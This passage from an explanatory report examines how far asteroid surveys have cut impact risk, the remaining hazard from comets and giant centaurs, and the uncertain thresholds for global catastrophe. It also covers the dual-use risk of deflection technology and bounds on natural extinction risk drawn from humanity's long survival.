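Completeness cannot really have fallen since 2021, because asteroids rarely drop out of the catalogue. The last three rows differ because the teams used different data and methods. Catalina's main telescope can detect objects about eight times fainter than ATLAS can, but it covers less of the sky and does not monitor the far south. Deienno and colleagues checked 350,000 simulated asteroids against the records of both surveys and found that ATLAS had covered many parts of the sky where Catalina could have missed asteroids. Many of these asteroids had steeply tilted, elongated orbits that could bring them closest to the Earth over the southern hemisphere. For large, bright asteroids, wide coverage matters more than sensitivity, so Deienno and colleagues consider ATLAS the better guide to how many there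 are.

There is also a case for the higher figure. Nesvorný and colleagues count each asteroid once, however often Catalina detects it, and there are few large asteroids to count. They acknowledged that Harris and Chodas, who use every repeat detection from every survey, might have the more accurate estimate for bright asteroids. The ranges for NEOMOD2 and ATLAS overlap, but 95 per cent is at the very top of NEOMOD2's range and outside ATLAS's.

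Astronomers still usually estimate that 95 per cent of kilometre-sized asteroids have been found. *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (Hadjara, Pomazan and colleagues, October 2026), a proposal for new telescopes, gives this figure in describing the state of the field and does not make a new estimate.

At 88 per cent completeness, 12 per cent of the asteroids are undiscovered, compared with 5 per cent at 95 per cent completeness. With Ord's total of 920 asteroids, that is about 110 instead of 46. The residual risk is then 2.4 times as high, or 1 in 50,000 a century instead of 1 in 120,000. If the ATLAS estimate is right, astronomers may still not have reached the 90 per cent that NASA promised for 2008. But they have cut the risk from kilometre-sized asteroids at least eightfold, and perhaps about twentyfold.

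### Why the estimated risk fell

The lower count of kilometre-sized asteroids that Morrison described in 2004 halved the estimated risk from them. Surveys then ruled out 88 to 95 per cent of these asteroids as threats, which cut the estimate by a further factor of 8 to 20 and so accounts for most of the reduction.

For smaller asteroids, the estimated risk fell mostly because the population estimate was revised. The 2003 study assumed that the number of asteroids rises steadily as size falls, which gives a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Harris used the survey data to show that the line dips. There are fewer asteroids between about 50 and 500 metres wide than the straight line predicts, and they hit Earth about a third as often as it predicts. Two-thirds of the risk that the study had assigned to these asteroids was, in Harris's words, "gone already, without even looking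 at the sky". The US National Research Council's report *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) noted that an earlier analysis of Spacewatch data and counts of small, fresh craters on the Moon and Mars both broadly fitted the dip. Harris suggested that the dip may come from a difference in structure. Asteroids wider than about 200 metres tend to be loose piles of rubble, which collisions break up easily, while smaller ones are solid rock.

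Both revisions changed estimates of the average number of deaths a year from impacts. In the early 1990s, Morrison and colleagues estimated more than 3,000. The 2003 study forecast that astronomers would have found 75 per cent of the kilometre-sized asteroids by 2008, and that about 300 deaths a year would remain. Harris kept the study's figures for the damage from each size of impact but used the new estimate of the asteroid population, which lowered the total to about 80.

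Harris compared this with the risk of dying in a fireworks accident, and the two risks are similar. Eighty deaths a year among the 6.7 billion people alive in 2008 is a risk of about 1 in 1.2 million over a seventy-year life. The list of causes of death from the 1990s gives the risk from fireworks as 1 in a million.

The National Research Council estimated that asteroids would kill an average of 91 people a year, using an updated calculation by Harris and assuming that 85 per cent of kilometre-sized asteroids had been found. About half of those deaths came from the kilometre-sized asteroids still undiscovered and half from everything smaller. Under the same assumptions, the figure before the survey was more than 1,000. Finding 85 per cent of the kilometre-sized asteroids therefore cut the expected deaths by over 90 per cent, because the largest asteroids are the easiest to find. For comparison,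 the council listed 36,000 deaths a year from earthquakes, 1.2 million from road accidents and three to seven from shark attacks.

These death tolls are much less certain than the asteroid counts. The council used a lower estimate of deaths from tsunamis, which it said might not be warranted, and a higher estimate of deaths from explosions in the atmosphere. It also assumed that an impact at the threshold for global catastrophe, which it took to be 1.5 kilometres, would kill a tenth of the world's people, while Morrison and colleagues had assumed a quarter. Part of the drop from more than 3,000 to the council's pre-survey figure of more than 1,000 therefore comes from changes in the assumed death tolls. The later drop to 91 is more reliable, since the council used the same assumptions before and after the search.

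### Asteroids wider than 140 metres

Estimates of how often asteroids wider than 140 metres hit the Earth have changed little over decades. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* compares older estimates with a new one. Nugent and colleagues generated five million simulated asteroids with NEOMOD2, a model of the near-Earth object population, and used a NASA service to follow each one for 150 years. Three hit the Earth, which is a chance of 4 in a billion per asteroid per year. Multiplying that by an estimated 22,800 real asteroids gives one impact in about 11,000 years.

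An estimate based on only three hits could easily be a few times too low or too high, and earlier estimates fall on both sides of it. The astronomer Ernst Öpik's 1958 figure works out to one impact in 22,000 years, and both Harris and Chodas in 2021 and Nesvorný and colleagues in 2024 got about one in 25,000. The extremes are one in 2,000 years, from a 1997 paper by Toon and colleagues, and roughly one in 100,000, from a 2018 model.

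There is no trend in these numbers, although astronomers knew of very few near-Earth asteroids in 1958 and now know of more than 42,000. Nugent and colleagues infer that the undiscovered asteroids probably have orbits much like those of the known ones, as the residual-risk formula assumes. This support for the formula is limited, because an error of two or three times could go unnoticed among estimates that differ fiftyfold. Harris's threefold revision, for example, does not stand out among them. Nugent and colleagues add that estimates for asteroids wider than a kilometre have varied more, perhaps because so few asteroids are that large.

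The estimated frequency of impacts has stayed roughly level, so the risk from asteroids wider than 140 metres in the coming century falls mainly as astronomers find them. By January 2025 they had found 11,186, about half of an estimated 22,800, which would leave about 11,600 missing. That total is an average of three estimates, which put the share found by 2023 at 38, 47 and 55 per cent, so the number missing could be anywhere from about 8,000 to 16,000. Astronomers have misjudged this population before. In 2011 Mainzer and colleagues estimated a total of only 13,200, and if they had been right, the search would now be at least 85 per cent complete. When Congress's 2020 deadline passed, astronomers had found fewer than half of these asteroids, by most estimates.

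Two new telescopes should find most of the rest. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile has a mirror 8.4 metres across and will photograph the southern sky repeatedly for ten years. In 2008 Harris expected it to open in about 2012, but its survey began on 30 June 2026, according to the Rubin Observatory (2026).

In April 2026 the Rubin Observatory announced that it had found more than 11,000 new asteroids, including 33 near-Earth objects, in about six weeks of early observations. None of the 33 is a threat, and the largest is about 500 metres wide. Finding no new kilometre-sized near-Earth asteroids is consistent with a nearly complete catalogue, though a sample of 33 would be unlikely to include one anyway.

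The Rubin Observatory expects its full ten-year survey to add nearly 90,000 near-Earth objects and to raise the known share of those larger than 140 metres from about 40 per cent to about 70 per cent. Kurlander, Bernardinelli and colleagues (2025) simulated the survey in detail in *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* and forecast that about 127,000 near-Earth objects will be known by its end, three times as many as today.

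The other telescope is NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that NASA is building to find dangerous asteroids. Like WISE, it will detect dark asteroids as well as pale ones. It will orbit at a point 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth, where it can look along the Earth's orbit in both directions and spot asteroids that the Sun's glare hides from telescopes on the ground. NASA plans a five-year survey to find at least two-thirds of the undiscovered objects wider than 140 metres.

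In May NASA (2026) planned to launch NEO Surveyor no earlier than September 2027, and The Planetary Society's *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids* gives June 2028 as the latest launch date. In late October NASA (2026) reported progress on the sunshade, the spacecraft's largest component.

If astronomers reach 70 per cent completeness with Rubin and find two-thirds of the remaining asteroids with NEO Surveyor, they will have found 90 per cent, Congress's target for 2020. The surveys will overlap, so the real total could be lower. Even if NEO Surveyor launches in September 2027, its five-year survey could not end before late 2032, and Rubin's will run until 2036.

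## What impact risk did the surveys leave?

Astronomers can rule out an impact by a near-Earth asteroid because it goes round the Sun every few years, which gives them repeated chances to find it and work out its orbit. A long-period comet takes more than 200 years, and often many thousands, and spends nearly all of that time too far away for any telescope to see. Most of these comets come from the Oort cloud, a shell of icy bodies around the solar system. As *Long-Period Comets and the Oort Cloud* explains, they arrive at random from every part of the sky, so astronomers cannot catalogue them in advance. Shores, Jedicke and colleagues point out in *The Impact Risk of Long Period Objects* that the risk of an unexpected impact by a kilometre-sized asteroid has fallen by more than 90 per cent in three decades, while the risk from long-period objects has stayed the same.

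Comets with shorter orbits are less of a problem. *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth* (Chapman, 2004) estimates that about 6 per cent of near-Earth objects came from the family of comets whose orbits Jupiter controls. Most of these have stopped giving off gas, and the surveys find them the same way they find asteroids.

### How much warning a comet gives

A comet is faint until the Sun warms it enough to give off gas and dust. This generally happens inside Jupiter's orbit, and a comet takes only nine months to travel from there to Earth's orbit, according to Yeomans and Chamberlin (2011) in *Comparing the Earth Impact Flux from Comets and Near-Earth Asteroids*. Hemmelgarn, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *How Meteor Showers Can Guide the Search for Long Period Comets*, allow for up to two years of warning, which is realistic only if astronomers spot the comet well beyond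 Jupiter.

Aerospace America recounts that astronomers discovered Comet Siding Spring in January 2013, when it was seven times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and that it passed close to Mars in October 2014. Astronomers had about 21 months' notice, but they needed about six of those months to establish that the comet would miss Mars. If a comet were heading for the Earth, any mission to deflect it would have to fit into the time left.

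Astronomers have had less warning of most comets than they had of Siding Spring. Inno, Scuderi and colleagues (2024), in *How much earlier would LSST have discovered currently known long-period comets?*, examined more than 1,100 comets on very long or open-ended orbits. Astronomers had found about 85 per cent of them within a year before or after their closest approach to the Sun, and 72 were already moving away from the Sun when they were found. The team calculated that the Rubin Observatory would have found about 40 per cent of the same comets at least five years before their closest approach if its ten-year survey had been running. That may be optimistic for comets in general, because astronomers had already found every comet in the sample with less sensitive telescopes, and Rubin would find fainter comets later in their approach.

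Hemmelgarn and colleagues propose using meteor showers to look for some comets before they brighten. A comet that returns at least every 4,000 years or so can leave a stream of grit dense enough to cause a shower when the Earth crosses it. The meteors' paths show roughly what orbit the comet follows, but not where it is along that orbit. The team tested the idea on 17 showers whose parent comets astronomers think they know. On average, each comet would have been about 1.5 degrees, or three times the width of the full Moon, from the predicted search line. The method cannot find comets on longer orbits, because their streams are too thin to produce a visible shower.

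### What share of the risk comes from comets?

Chapman put comets at about 1 per cent of the total impact risk, a figure he took from NASA's 2003 study. The National Academies' *Finding Hazardous Asteroids Using Infrared and Visible Wavelength Telescopes* (2019) also puts the chance of a long-period comet impact at 1 per cent of the chance of a near-Earth object impact. But The Planetary Society attributes 25 per cent of the hazard to comets, and Newberry thought they might pose as much risk as all the large asteroids still undiscovered.

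These figures partly measure different things. Chapman and The Planetary Society divided up the intrinsic risk, before any search had ruled out impacts, while Newberry compared comets with the risk that remains after the search. The table converts one kind of share into the other using Ord's figures for asteroids of 1 to 10 kilometres, which are 1 in 6,000 a century before the surveys and 1 in 120,000 after them.

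| Comets' share of intrinsic risk | Chance of a comet impact per century | Comets' share of residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 600,000 | 17% |
| 5% | 1 in 114,000 | 51% |
| 25% | 1 in 18,000 | 87% |

If comets make up 1 per cent of the intrinsic risk, as Chapman estimated, they thus make up 17 per cent of the residual risk, or about 8 per cent if astronomers have found only 88 per cent of the large asteroids. For Newberry to be right, comets would have to be about five times as dangerous as Chapman thought. The 1 and 25 per cent estimates do conflict, since both are shares of the intrinsic risk.

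The higher figure probably overstates the energy of comets. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, also suggested that comets might account for as much as a quarter of the serious hazard. They accepted that active comets cross the Earth's orbit only a few times for every hundred crossings by asteroids, but argued that comets' high speed lets them release up to ten times as much energy as asteroids of similar size.

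Yeomans and Chamberlin agree that a typical long-period comet hits at three times the speed of a typical asteroid, which gives it nine times the energy for the same mass. But a comet has less than a quarter of the density of a stony asteroid, so for the same size it releases only about twice as much energy. The difference matters because impacts become about four times rarer with each tenfold increase in energy. Suppose comets hit 5 per cent as often as asteroids of the same size. If they released ten times as much energy, comet impacts above a given energy would be about 20 per cent as frequent as asteroid impacts above that energy. If they released twice as much, the figure would be less than 8 per cent.

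Hemmelgarn and colleagues cite an upper limit of 6 per cent of all impacts. They also say that a comet 1 kilometre wide would release about 750,000 megatons, which is above the 1994 threshold for a global catastrophe. At the speed and density they assume, a comet of that size would release about 94,000 megatons, and one 2 kilometres wide would release 750,000.

The number of comets is uncertain too. *The Demographics of Long-Period Comets* estimates that one at least 2 kilometres wide hits the Earth every 150 million years. Morrison's 2004 figure for asteroids of that size was one every two million years, so comets would account for just over 1 per cent of such impacts. But *Big, Dangerous Comets Are More Common Than Previously Thought* describes a later study which found that there are probably seven times as many long-period comets wider than a kilometre as astronomers had thought. If that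 correction applied in full to the comets that reach the Earth's orbit, they would account for nearly 60 per cent of the residual risk. Shores and colleagues add that inactive objects on similar orbits, which give off no gas and so are hard to see, could be ten times as numerous as active ones.

### The largest comets

Comets make up a larger share of the biggest objects than of the smaller ones. Chapman thought comets might be about as numerous as asteroids among near-Earth objects wider than several kilometres. Weissman (2007), in *The cometary impactor flux at the Earth*, noted that Halley's Comet and Hale-Bopp are much larger than any near-Earth asteroid, and concluded that comets probably cause the most energetic impacts.

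Estimates of how often a 10-kilometre comet hits the Earth differ widely. Ord states that such comets hit about as often as asteroids of that size, which implies a chance of about 1 in 1.5 million a century. Siraj and Loeb (2021), in *Breakup of a Long-Period Comet as the Origin of the Dinosaur Extinction*, give a much lower background rate of one impact every 3.8 to 11 billion years, or between 1 in 38 million and 1 in 110 million a century. Even the lowest of these chances is higher than Ord's limit of 1 in 150 million for the remaining asteroids, so most of the remaining risk of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs comes from comets.

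Siraj and Loeb think the estimated background rate is too low because the Sun's gravity pulls apart some comets that pass close to it. Each of these comets produces many fragments that cross the Earth's orbit, which could make impacts of that size ten times as frequent. They also argue that a comet fragment explains the dinosaur-killing impact better than an asteroid does, because the object was made of carbonaceous chondrite, a dark, primitive material that they took to be uncommon among large asteroids.

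Desch and colleagues objected that 30 to 50 per cent of possible asteroid impactors have this composition, not the 10 per cent that Siraj and Loeb had assumed. They also thought that each break-up would produce fewer fragments, and that the two corrections together make it more likely that the impactor was an asteroid than a comet. In *Reply to Desch et al. (2021)* (2021), Siraj and Loeb replied that one source for the higher percentage shows only that half of near-Earth objects are dark, not what they are made of. Whether the dinosaurs' impactor was an asteroid or a comet remains unresolved, but the answer has little effect on the risk in the coming century. Even if the background rate were ten times higher, the chance of such an impact would be between 1 in 3.8 million and 1 in 11 million.

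### Giant comets and clusters of impacts

All of these estimates are based on a roughly steady impact rate. In *Centaurs as a hazard to civilization*, Napier, Asher and colleagues (2015) argue that the rate rises and falls, and that counting today's asteroids misses the main danger. Centaurs are icy bodies, some more than 100 kilometres wide, that cross or approach the orbits of the giant planets. Centaurs' orbits are unstable, and some end up in the inner solar system. Napier and colleagues calculate that one at least 100 kilometres wide moves into a short-period, Earth-crossing orbit about every 30,000 years. It would bring in about a hundred times the mass of all present near-Earth objects, then break up over thousands of years.

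In this account, besides colliding with one large fragment, the Earth could pass through a dense trail of debris. Hundreds or thousands of objects could then explode in the atmosphere within a few hours, each with the energy of a large nuclear weapon. The finer debris could block as much sunlight as the dust from a million-megaton asteroid impact. Napier and colleagues expect one such passage, or a few at most, while a giant comet breaks up over some 10,000 years. With one passage per comet and one comet every 30,000 years, the chance of a passage would average 1 in 300 per century, twenty times Ord's intrinsic risk from asteroids of 1 to 10 kilometres.

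Some of their evidence comes from 41 craters that have been dated fairly precisely, all wider than 3 kilometres and formed in the past 500 million years. They found that the craters' ages fell into clusters. The Chicxulub crater, for instance, formed within about 2,500 years of a 24-kilometre crater at Boltysh in Ukraine. They put the odds against such a coincidence at 2,500 to 1.

Napier and colleagues also think that a giant comet arrived some 20,000 years ago and that the 5-kilometre-wide Comet Encke is one of its remnants. Every year the Earth passes through a broad stream of related debris, which produces the Taurid meteor showers. They suggest that encounters with this debris may have caused a sudden cooling 12,800 years ago and the collapse of several early civilisations around 2350 BC, but acknowledge that both links are controversial.

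Forty-one craters are a small sample, because erosion and geological activity have destroyed most of the record. Chapman wrote in 2004 that the average impact rate on the Earth and Moon has varied by little more than a factor of two over 3.5 billion years. But he accepted that there must have been brief spikes, which an average over such long periods could easily hide.

In the 2008 commentary that Morrison reprinted, Harris had already rejected one version of the claim about recent impacts, that several kilometre-sized objects had hit the Earth during the Holocene, the period since the last ice age. He concluded that this was inconsistent with what astronomers see in the sky "by about two orders of magnitude", or a factor of about a hundred. This is a strong argument against several large impacts, because a swarm that produced them should have left many similar objects for the surveys to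 find. It is weaker against dust and small fragments, which disperse or erode more quickly and which the surveys were not designed to count.

Even if Napier and colleagues are right about the past 20,000 years, the danger this century could be low. They think the dust that Encke now releases follows a path well away from the Earth. A new giant comet would also be easy to detect. Astronomers discovered C/2014 UN271, which is more than 100 kilometres wide, when it was 29 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. Napier and colleagues themselves expect human activity to produce the main existential hazards of the next few centuries.

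### How large does an impact have to be?

The risk of a global catastrophe would be uncertain even if the impact rate were known exactly, because nobody knows how large an impact would have to be to cause one. *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids* (Morrison 2005) used Toon's models of atmospheric dust to set the threshold at an asteroid about 2 kilometres wide. A dissenting note in the National Research Council's 2010 report gave 3 kilometres as the best estimate and objected that the council's figure of 91 deaths a year assumed a much lower threshold.

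The Planetary Society considers any threshold from 0.5 to 5 kilometres realistic. A 5-kilometre asteroid has a thousand times the energy of a 0.5-kilometre one, so impacts at the smaller size should be about 64 times as common. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore affects the estimated risk more than the surveys, which reduced it by a factor of 8 to 20. If the true threshold is well below a kilometre, the surveys have also removed a smaller share of the risk, because many smaller asteroids are still undiscovered.

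There may be no single threshold. Besides dust, soot from burning forests would block sunlight after an impact, as would sulphate droplets if the asteroid hit rock rich in sulphur. Boslough (2019), in *Uncertainty and Risk at the Catastrophe Threshold*, points out that the amount of soot or greenhouse gas would depend on where the asteroid landed, and that the same object might do little global harm if it fell in a deep ocean. Sagan and Ostro listed acid rain and damage to the ozone layer among the other probable effects of the impact that killed the dinosaurs. They thought several such shocks in quick succession would be worse than the sum of their effects, because species that survived one could die in the next.

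NASA's risk calculations do not resolve this. In a conference presentation, Mathias (2019) described the agency's standard model of global effects as "completely based on assumptions and not tied to specific physics". The model covers effects ranging from disrupted weather in one region to human extinction. It also produces the largest part of the total hazard in NASA's simulations, so the hazard estimate depends on largely guessed effects as well as on the number of asteroids, which is the best-known part of the risk.

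The size needed for human extinction is even less certain. Morrison suggested in 2005 that 5 kilometres might be near the threshold, and noted that astronomers had already found all the near-Earth asteroids of that size. Boslough considers a 5-kilometre asteroid almost certain to cause a global catastrophe and kill billions of people, but doubts that it would usually cause a mass extinction. Such impacts happen about once every 30 million years, more often than mass extinctions. This comparison is only indirect evidence about humans. People live on every continent and can store food, which would help some survive, but nearly all depend on farming.

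In *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold* (2018), Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argues that researchers know least about the human consequences of an impact. He surveyed the literature on asteroid risk and found that it concentrated on physical and environmental effects. Researchers understood direct injuries fairly well, but for the consequences of a worldwide change in climate they mostly assumed a threshold for global catastrophe, which Baum thinks is deeply uncertain and might not exist. Whether a bad harvest becomes a famine depends on how governments share food and whether trade continues, and nobody has measured how people would respond after a large impact.

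The literature left out some consequences entirely. An asteroid explosion could look like a nuclear attack, and a government might retaliate before discovering the mistake. Baum proposed that policymakers should start to worry about accidental nuclear war at a size of 1 metre, and about global environmental effects at 100 metres. These limits are deliberately cautious and do not imply that most impacts of those sizes would be disastrous. By Chapman's figures, an object about 4 metres wide hits the atmosphere every year. None has started a war, so the chance that any one explosion would do so must be very small, though it would be higher during a military crisis.

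Baum concludes that governments should do more to reduce asteroid risk because the consequences are so poorly understood. He also argues that uncertainty about what would happen to survivors can be a reason to give catastrophes short of extinction similar priority to extinction. *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum 2022) contrasts the view of Bostrom and Ord, who expect civilisation to recover from most collapses, with Baum's own less optimistic work. The existential risk from impacts depends on which view is right. If the chance of an impact by an undiscovered asteroid is 1 in 120,000 a century, the existential risk is 1 in 12 million if 1 per cent of such impacts would cause permanent collapse, and 1 in 1.2 million if 10 per cent would.

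Baum's argument makes the absolute risk much harder to estimate, but the surveys still lowered it. If astronomers have ruled out impacts by 95 per cent of the asteroids of a given size, the risk from asteroids of that size has fallen about twentyfold, however many people an impact would kill.

### Could deflection be more dangerous than the asteroids?

Sagan and Ostro supported the search for asteroids but opposed building the means to deflect them before anyone had found a threat. The method most widely discussed in 1994 was to explode a series of nuclear weapons near an asteroid to nudge it off course. Sagan and Ostro argued that anyone who could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push a harmless one towards it, though this would be harder, but not enormously so. Someone could then destroy civilisation by redirecting an asteroid with a number of nuclear weapons too small to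 do so directly.

Sagan and Ostro gave the example of the asteroid 1991 OA, which will pass near the Earth in 2070. Explosions totalling about 60 megatons could put it on a collision course. Astronomers then knew of about 100 Earth-crossing asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and Sagan and Ostro expected only about one of them a century to come close enough for an attacker to redirect. If astronomers catalogued all of the estimated 2,000, an attacker might have to wait only a few years. The catalogue now contains perhaps 800 to 900 asteroids wider than a kilometre, so by the same reasoning an opportunity would come every 11 to 13 years.

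The estimated natural risk of a catastrophic impact was then one in a few thousand a century. Sagan and Ostro thought the risk of someone misusing deflection technology was unknown but probably much higher, given that people such as Hitler and Stalin had led powerful states. They proposed waiting to develop it, because a survey should give decades of warning and later technology would be cheaper and safer. The surveys have since strengthened the argument for waiting. Ord puts the remaining risk from kilometre-sized asteroids at 1 in 120,000 a century, so even a very small chance of misuse would outweigh the danger that deflection could prevent.

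An attacker's main difficulty is that deflecting an asteroid toward Earth would be slow and hard to hide. Sagan and Ostro acknowledged that other countries would probably be watching any suitable asteroid, and that the several explosions needed might give the attacker away. Any country with the same technology could try to push the asteroid back. They doubted that these safeguards were enough, since countries might not share their observations and nobody was likely to pay for detecting explosions 300 million kilometres away. It also seems unlikely that a government with nuclear weapons would choose a weapon that takes years to arrive and would devastate its own country. This argument assumes a government that weighs the consequences, but Sagan and Ostro also worried about leaders who would welcome the destruction.

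Deflection does not always require nuclear weapons. In September 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. Such a spacecraft is much less useful as a weapon than a stock of large nuclear explosives, but it would also do little against an asteroid several kilometres wide. Baum (2019), in *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*, therefore weighs the impacts that nuclear deflection might prevent against the wars it might make more likely. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay about the misuse of methods for moving asteroids and comets, recommends more research on future weapons of mass destruction and on how countries will share resources in space.

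Building a defence against asteroids can wait until a threat is found because astronomers can expect decades of warning, but a long-period comet that arrives within a year or two of its discovery would leave too little time to build one. Sagan and Ostro accepted this, but they thought the world probably could not afford a defence against comets and that it would create even less acceptable risks.

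## What does humanity's long survival say about all natural risks together?

A complete catalogue of asteroids and comets would cover only one kind of natural hazard. To estimate the total risk, researchers would have to add the risks from eruptions, exploding stars and all other natural threats to human survival, and they would still miss any that nobody has discovered. *Summary of The Precipice*, a digest of Ord's book, notes that scientists first detected signs of energy bursts from exploding stars only in the 1960s. Scientists still do not know what caused several of the mass extinctions in the fossil record.

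*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) puts a limit on the total natural risk without listing each hazard. Humans have survived all natural dangers, known and unknown, for at least 200,000 years. If the total risk had been very high, they would almost certainly have died out by now, so the length of their survival limits how high it can have been.

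### From a survival record to a bound

Suppose that humans face the same small chance of extinction, m, every year. To last t years they have to survive each of those years in turn, and the chance of doing so is

exp(−mt)

If the risk of natural extinction were 1 per cent per century, an example from Ord's book, humanity's chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would be about 2 in a billion. Either humans have been extraordinarily lucky or the risk has been well below 1 per cent.

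Snyder-Beattie and colleagues repeated this calculation for extinction rates from 1 in 100 million a year up to 1 in 10,000. Statisticians call the result the likelihood of a rate, which here means the probability that humans would have survived 200,000 years if that rate were the true one. At 1 in 100 million a year, humans would almost certainly have survived that long, so the likelihood is close to 1. The team compared the likelihood of every other rate with this one.

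Setting exp(−mt) equal to 0.1 gives mt = 2.3. With t at 200,000 years, m is 1 in 87,000 a year. At any higher rate, humans would have been less than a tenth as likely to last this long as at a negligible rate. The team wanted a bound they could hold with near certainty, so they lowered the relative likelihood to one in a million. That gives mt = 13.8, which makes m about 1 in 14,000 a year.

Doubling the length of the record halves the bound, and that length depends on who counts as human. Anatomically modern fossils from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old. A find from Morocco is about 315,000 years old, though its braincase may be more primitive. The record is longer still if it starts when the ancestors of modern humans and Neanderthals separated, or when the genus *Homo* appeared.

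| Start of the record | Years | Yearly bound (likelihood 0.1) | Per century | Yearly bound (likelihood one in a million) | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 140 |
| Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 230 |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 430 |
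| Genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 1,400 |

The bottom row gives the most reassuring figures, but they are for the extinction of the whole genus rather than a single species. The genus survived for two million years although every species in it except ours died out. For much of that time several species of *Homo* were alive at once, and a disaster would have had to kill all of them to end the genus. Only our species is left now, though it lives on more continents than any of the others did.

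The assumption of a constant extinction rate comes from the fossil record, where it fits many groups of animals well. If the rate varied, the same formula bounds its average over the whole period.

### What a likelihood leaves out

A relative likelihood of 0.1 is the chance of so long a record if the true rate is 1 in 87,000, not the chance that the true rate is above 1 in 87,000. Working out how likely the rate itself is also requires a prior, a judgement of how plausible each rate was before considering the record. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, notes that someone who strongly favoured high rates beforehand might still believe in one afterwards.

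The estimate can depend heavily on the choice of prior. If all rates from zero upwards start out equally plausible, the chance that the true rate is above 1 in 87,000 a year is 10 per cent. If instead each tenfold range of rates starts out equally plausible, with the lowest rate set at 1 in 100 million a year, the chance is only about 0.6 per cent.

In the talk *Will we cause our own extinction?*, Ord (2015) put the total natural risk per century at less than 1 per cent and probably less than 0.1 per cent. In *The Precipice*, he was extremely confident that it was below 0.34 per cent, and his best guess was that it was below 0.05 per cent.

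The 0.34 per cent figure is a bound like those in the table. At that risk, humans would have had about a 1 in 900 chance of surviving 2,000 centuries, so Ord's standard of proof falls between the two used in the 2019 paper. The 0.05 per cent figure is 1 in 2,000, or one divided by the number of centuries survived. At that risk, the chance of surviving this long is 37 per cent, so the record gives no reason to reject the figure. It is also the average risk if every rate is treated as equally plausible before considering the survival record.

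Other formulas give other best guesses from the same record. Baum divided one by three times the number of periods survived, a formula engineers use for equipment that has never failed. The result is about 2 in a million a year, or 1 in 6,000 a century, which is a third of Ord's figure.

### Cross-checks from other species

The survival record covers only one species, which has not yet died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore compared their bound with the background extinction rate, the rate at which species die out from natural causes. Biologists usually express this rate in extinctions per million species-years. At a rate of one, a species has a 1 in a million chance of dying out each year.

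| Evidence | Rate per year | Rate per century |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal fossils, highest estimate | 1 in 560,000 | 1 in 5,600 |
| Mammal fossils of the past 66 million years | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 25,000 |
| Primate family trees from DNA | 1 in 2.8 to 4.6 million | 1 in 28,000 to 46,000 |
| Hominin species, with a median lifespan of 970,000 years | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 14,000 |
| Mass extinctions, counting 18 | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 300,000 |
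| Mass extinctions, counting the largest five | 1 in 108 million | 1 in 1.1 million |

All of these rates are well below the 200,000-year bounds. The highest mammal estimate is slightly above the tighter of the two bounds for *Homo*, and at that rate a lineage would have less than a 3 per cent chance of lasting two million years. But most biologists' figures are lower. De Vos, Joppa and colleagues (2015) argued in *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction* that even the usual benchmark of one extinction per million species-years is too high. They concluded from the fossils and family trees of many plants and animals that the typical rate is closer to 0.1, or a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction per century. Family trees show when living species branched apart, and biologists disagree about how well they reveal extinctions.

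Hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, are the closest comparison. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median hominin species spans about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after correcting for the fact that a species' oldest and youngest known fossils rarely mark its true beginning and end. Hominins thus seem to have died out faster than most mammals. Our own ancestors probably drove some of them to extinction, so part of that rate may not be natural in the sense used here.

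These comparisons probably overstate the danger to humans. A species can disappear from the fossil record by evolving into another, without any catastrophe. Humans also have a large population, a varied diet and a wide geographic range, all of which help protect a species from extinction. Their large bodies and long generations somewhat increase their risk.

Ord argues that people are now so widespread that perhaps only a mass extinction could kill them all. There have been five mass extinctions in about 540 million years, which is roughly a one in a million chance per century. That is less than a five-hundredth of his best guess from the survival record, but the lower figure depends on the judgement that no smaller event could kill everyone.

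### Why the surveys and the survival record do different jobs

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also compared their bound with the frequency of individual hazards. An asteroid at least a kilometre wide hits about once in 500,000 years, and one at least 5 kilometres wide about once in 6 million. The paper estimates that a supernova occurs dangerously close to Earth about once in 100 million years, and a gamma-ray burst about once in 170 million. Only the smaller super-eruptions, at perhaps one every 17,000 years, happen more often than the bound of 1 in 87,000 per year, and humans have evidently survived those.

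Kilometre-scale impacts are therefore almost six times rarer than the 200,000-year bound allows. If every one killed everyone, they would contribute an extinction risk of 1 in 5,000 a century, while humanity's survival record limits the total from all natural hazards to 1 in 870. Craters had already given astronomers a better limit on impact risk than the survival record could, and the surveys then lowered the estimate for this century much further. But even a perfect survey could remove at most about a sixth of the total risk that the survival record allows. That record is most useful for hazards that nobody can count, including undiscovered ones.

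The longer record of *Homo* offers some evidence about how deadly impacts are. In two million years, about four asteroids roughly a kilometre across should have hit Earth. If each had been certain to wipe out the genus, it would have had about a 2 per cent chance of surviving. Its survival fits the astronomers' view that extinction would take a much larger body. The record of our own species is too short to help, since there is only about a 1 in 3 chance that at least one such asteroid hit in 200,000 years.

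### The objection that only survivors can ask

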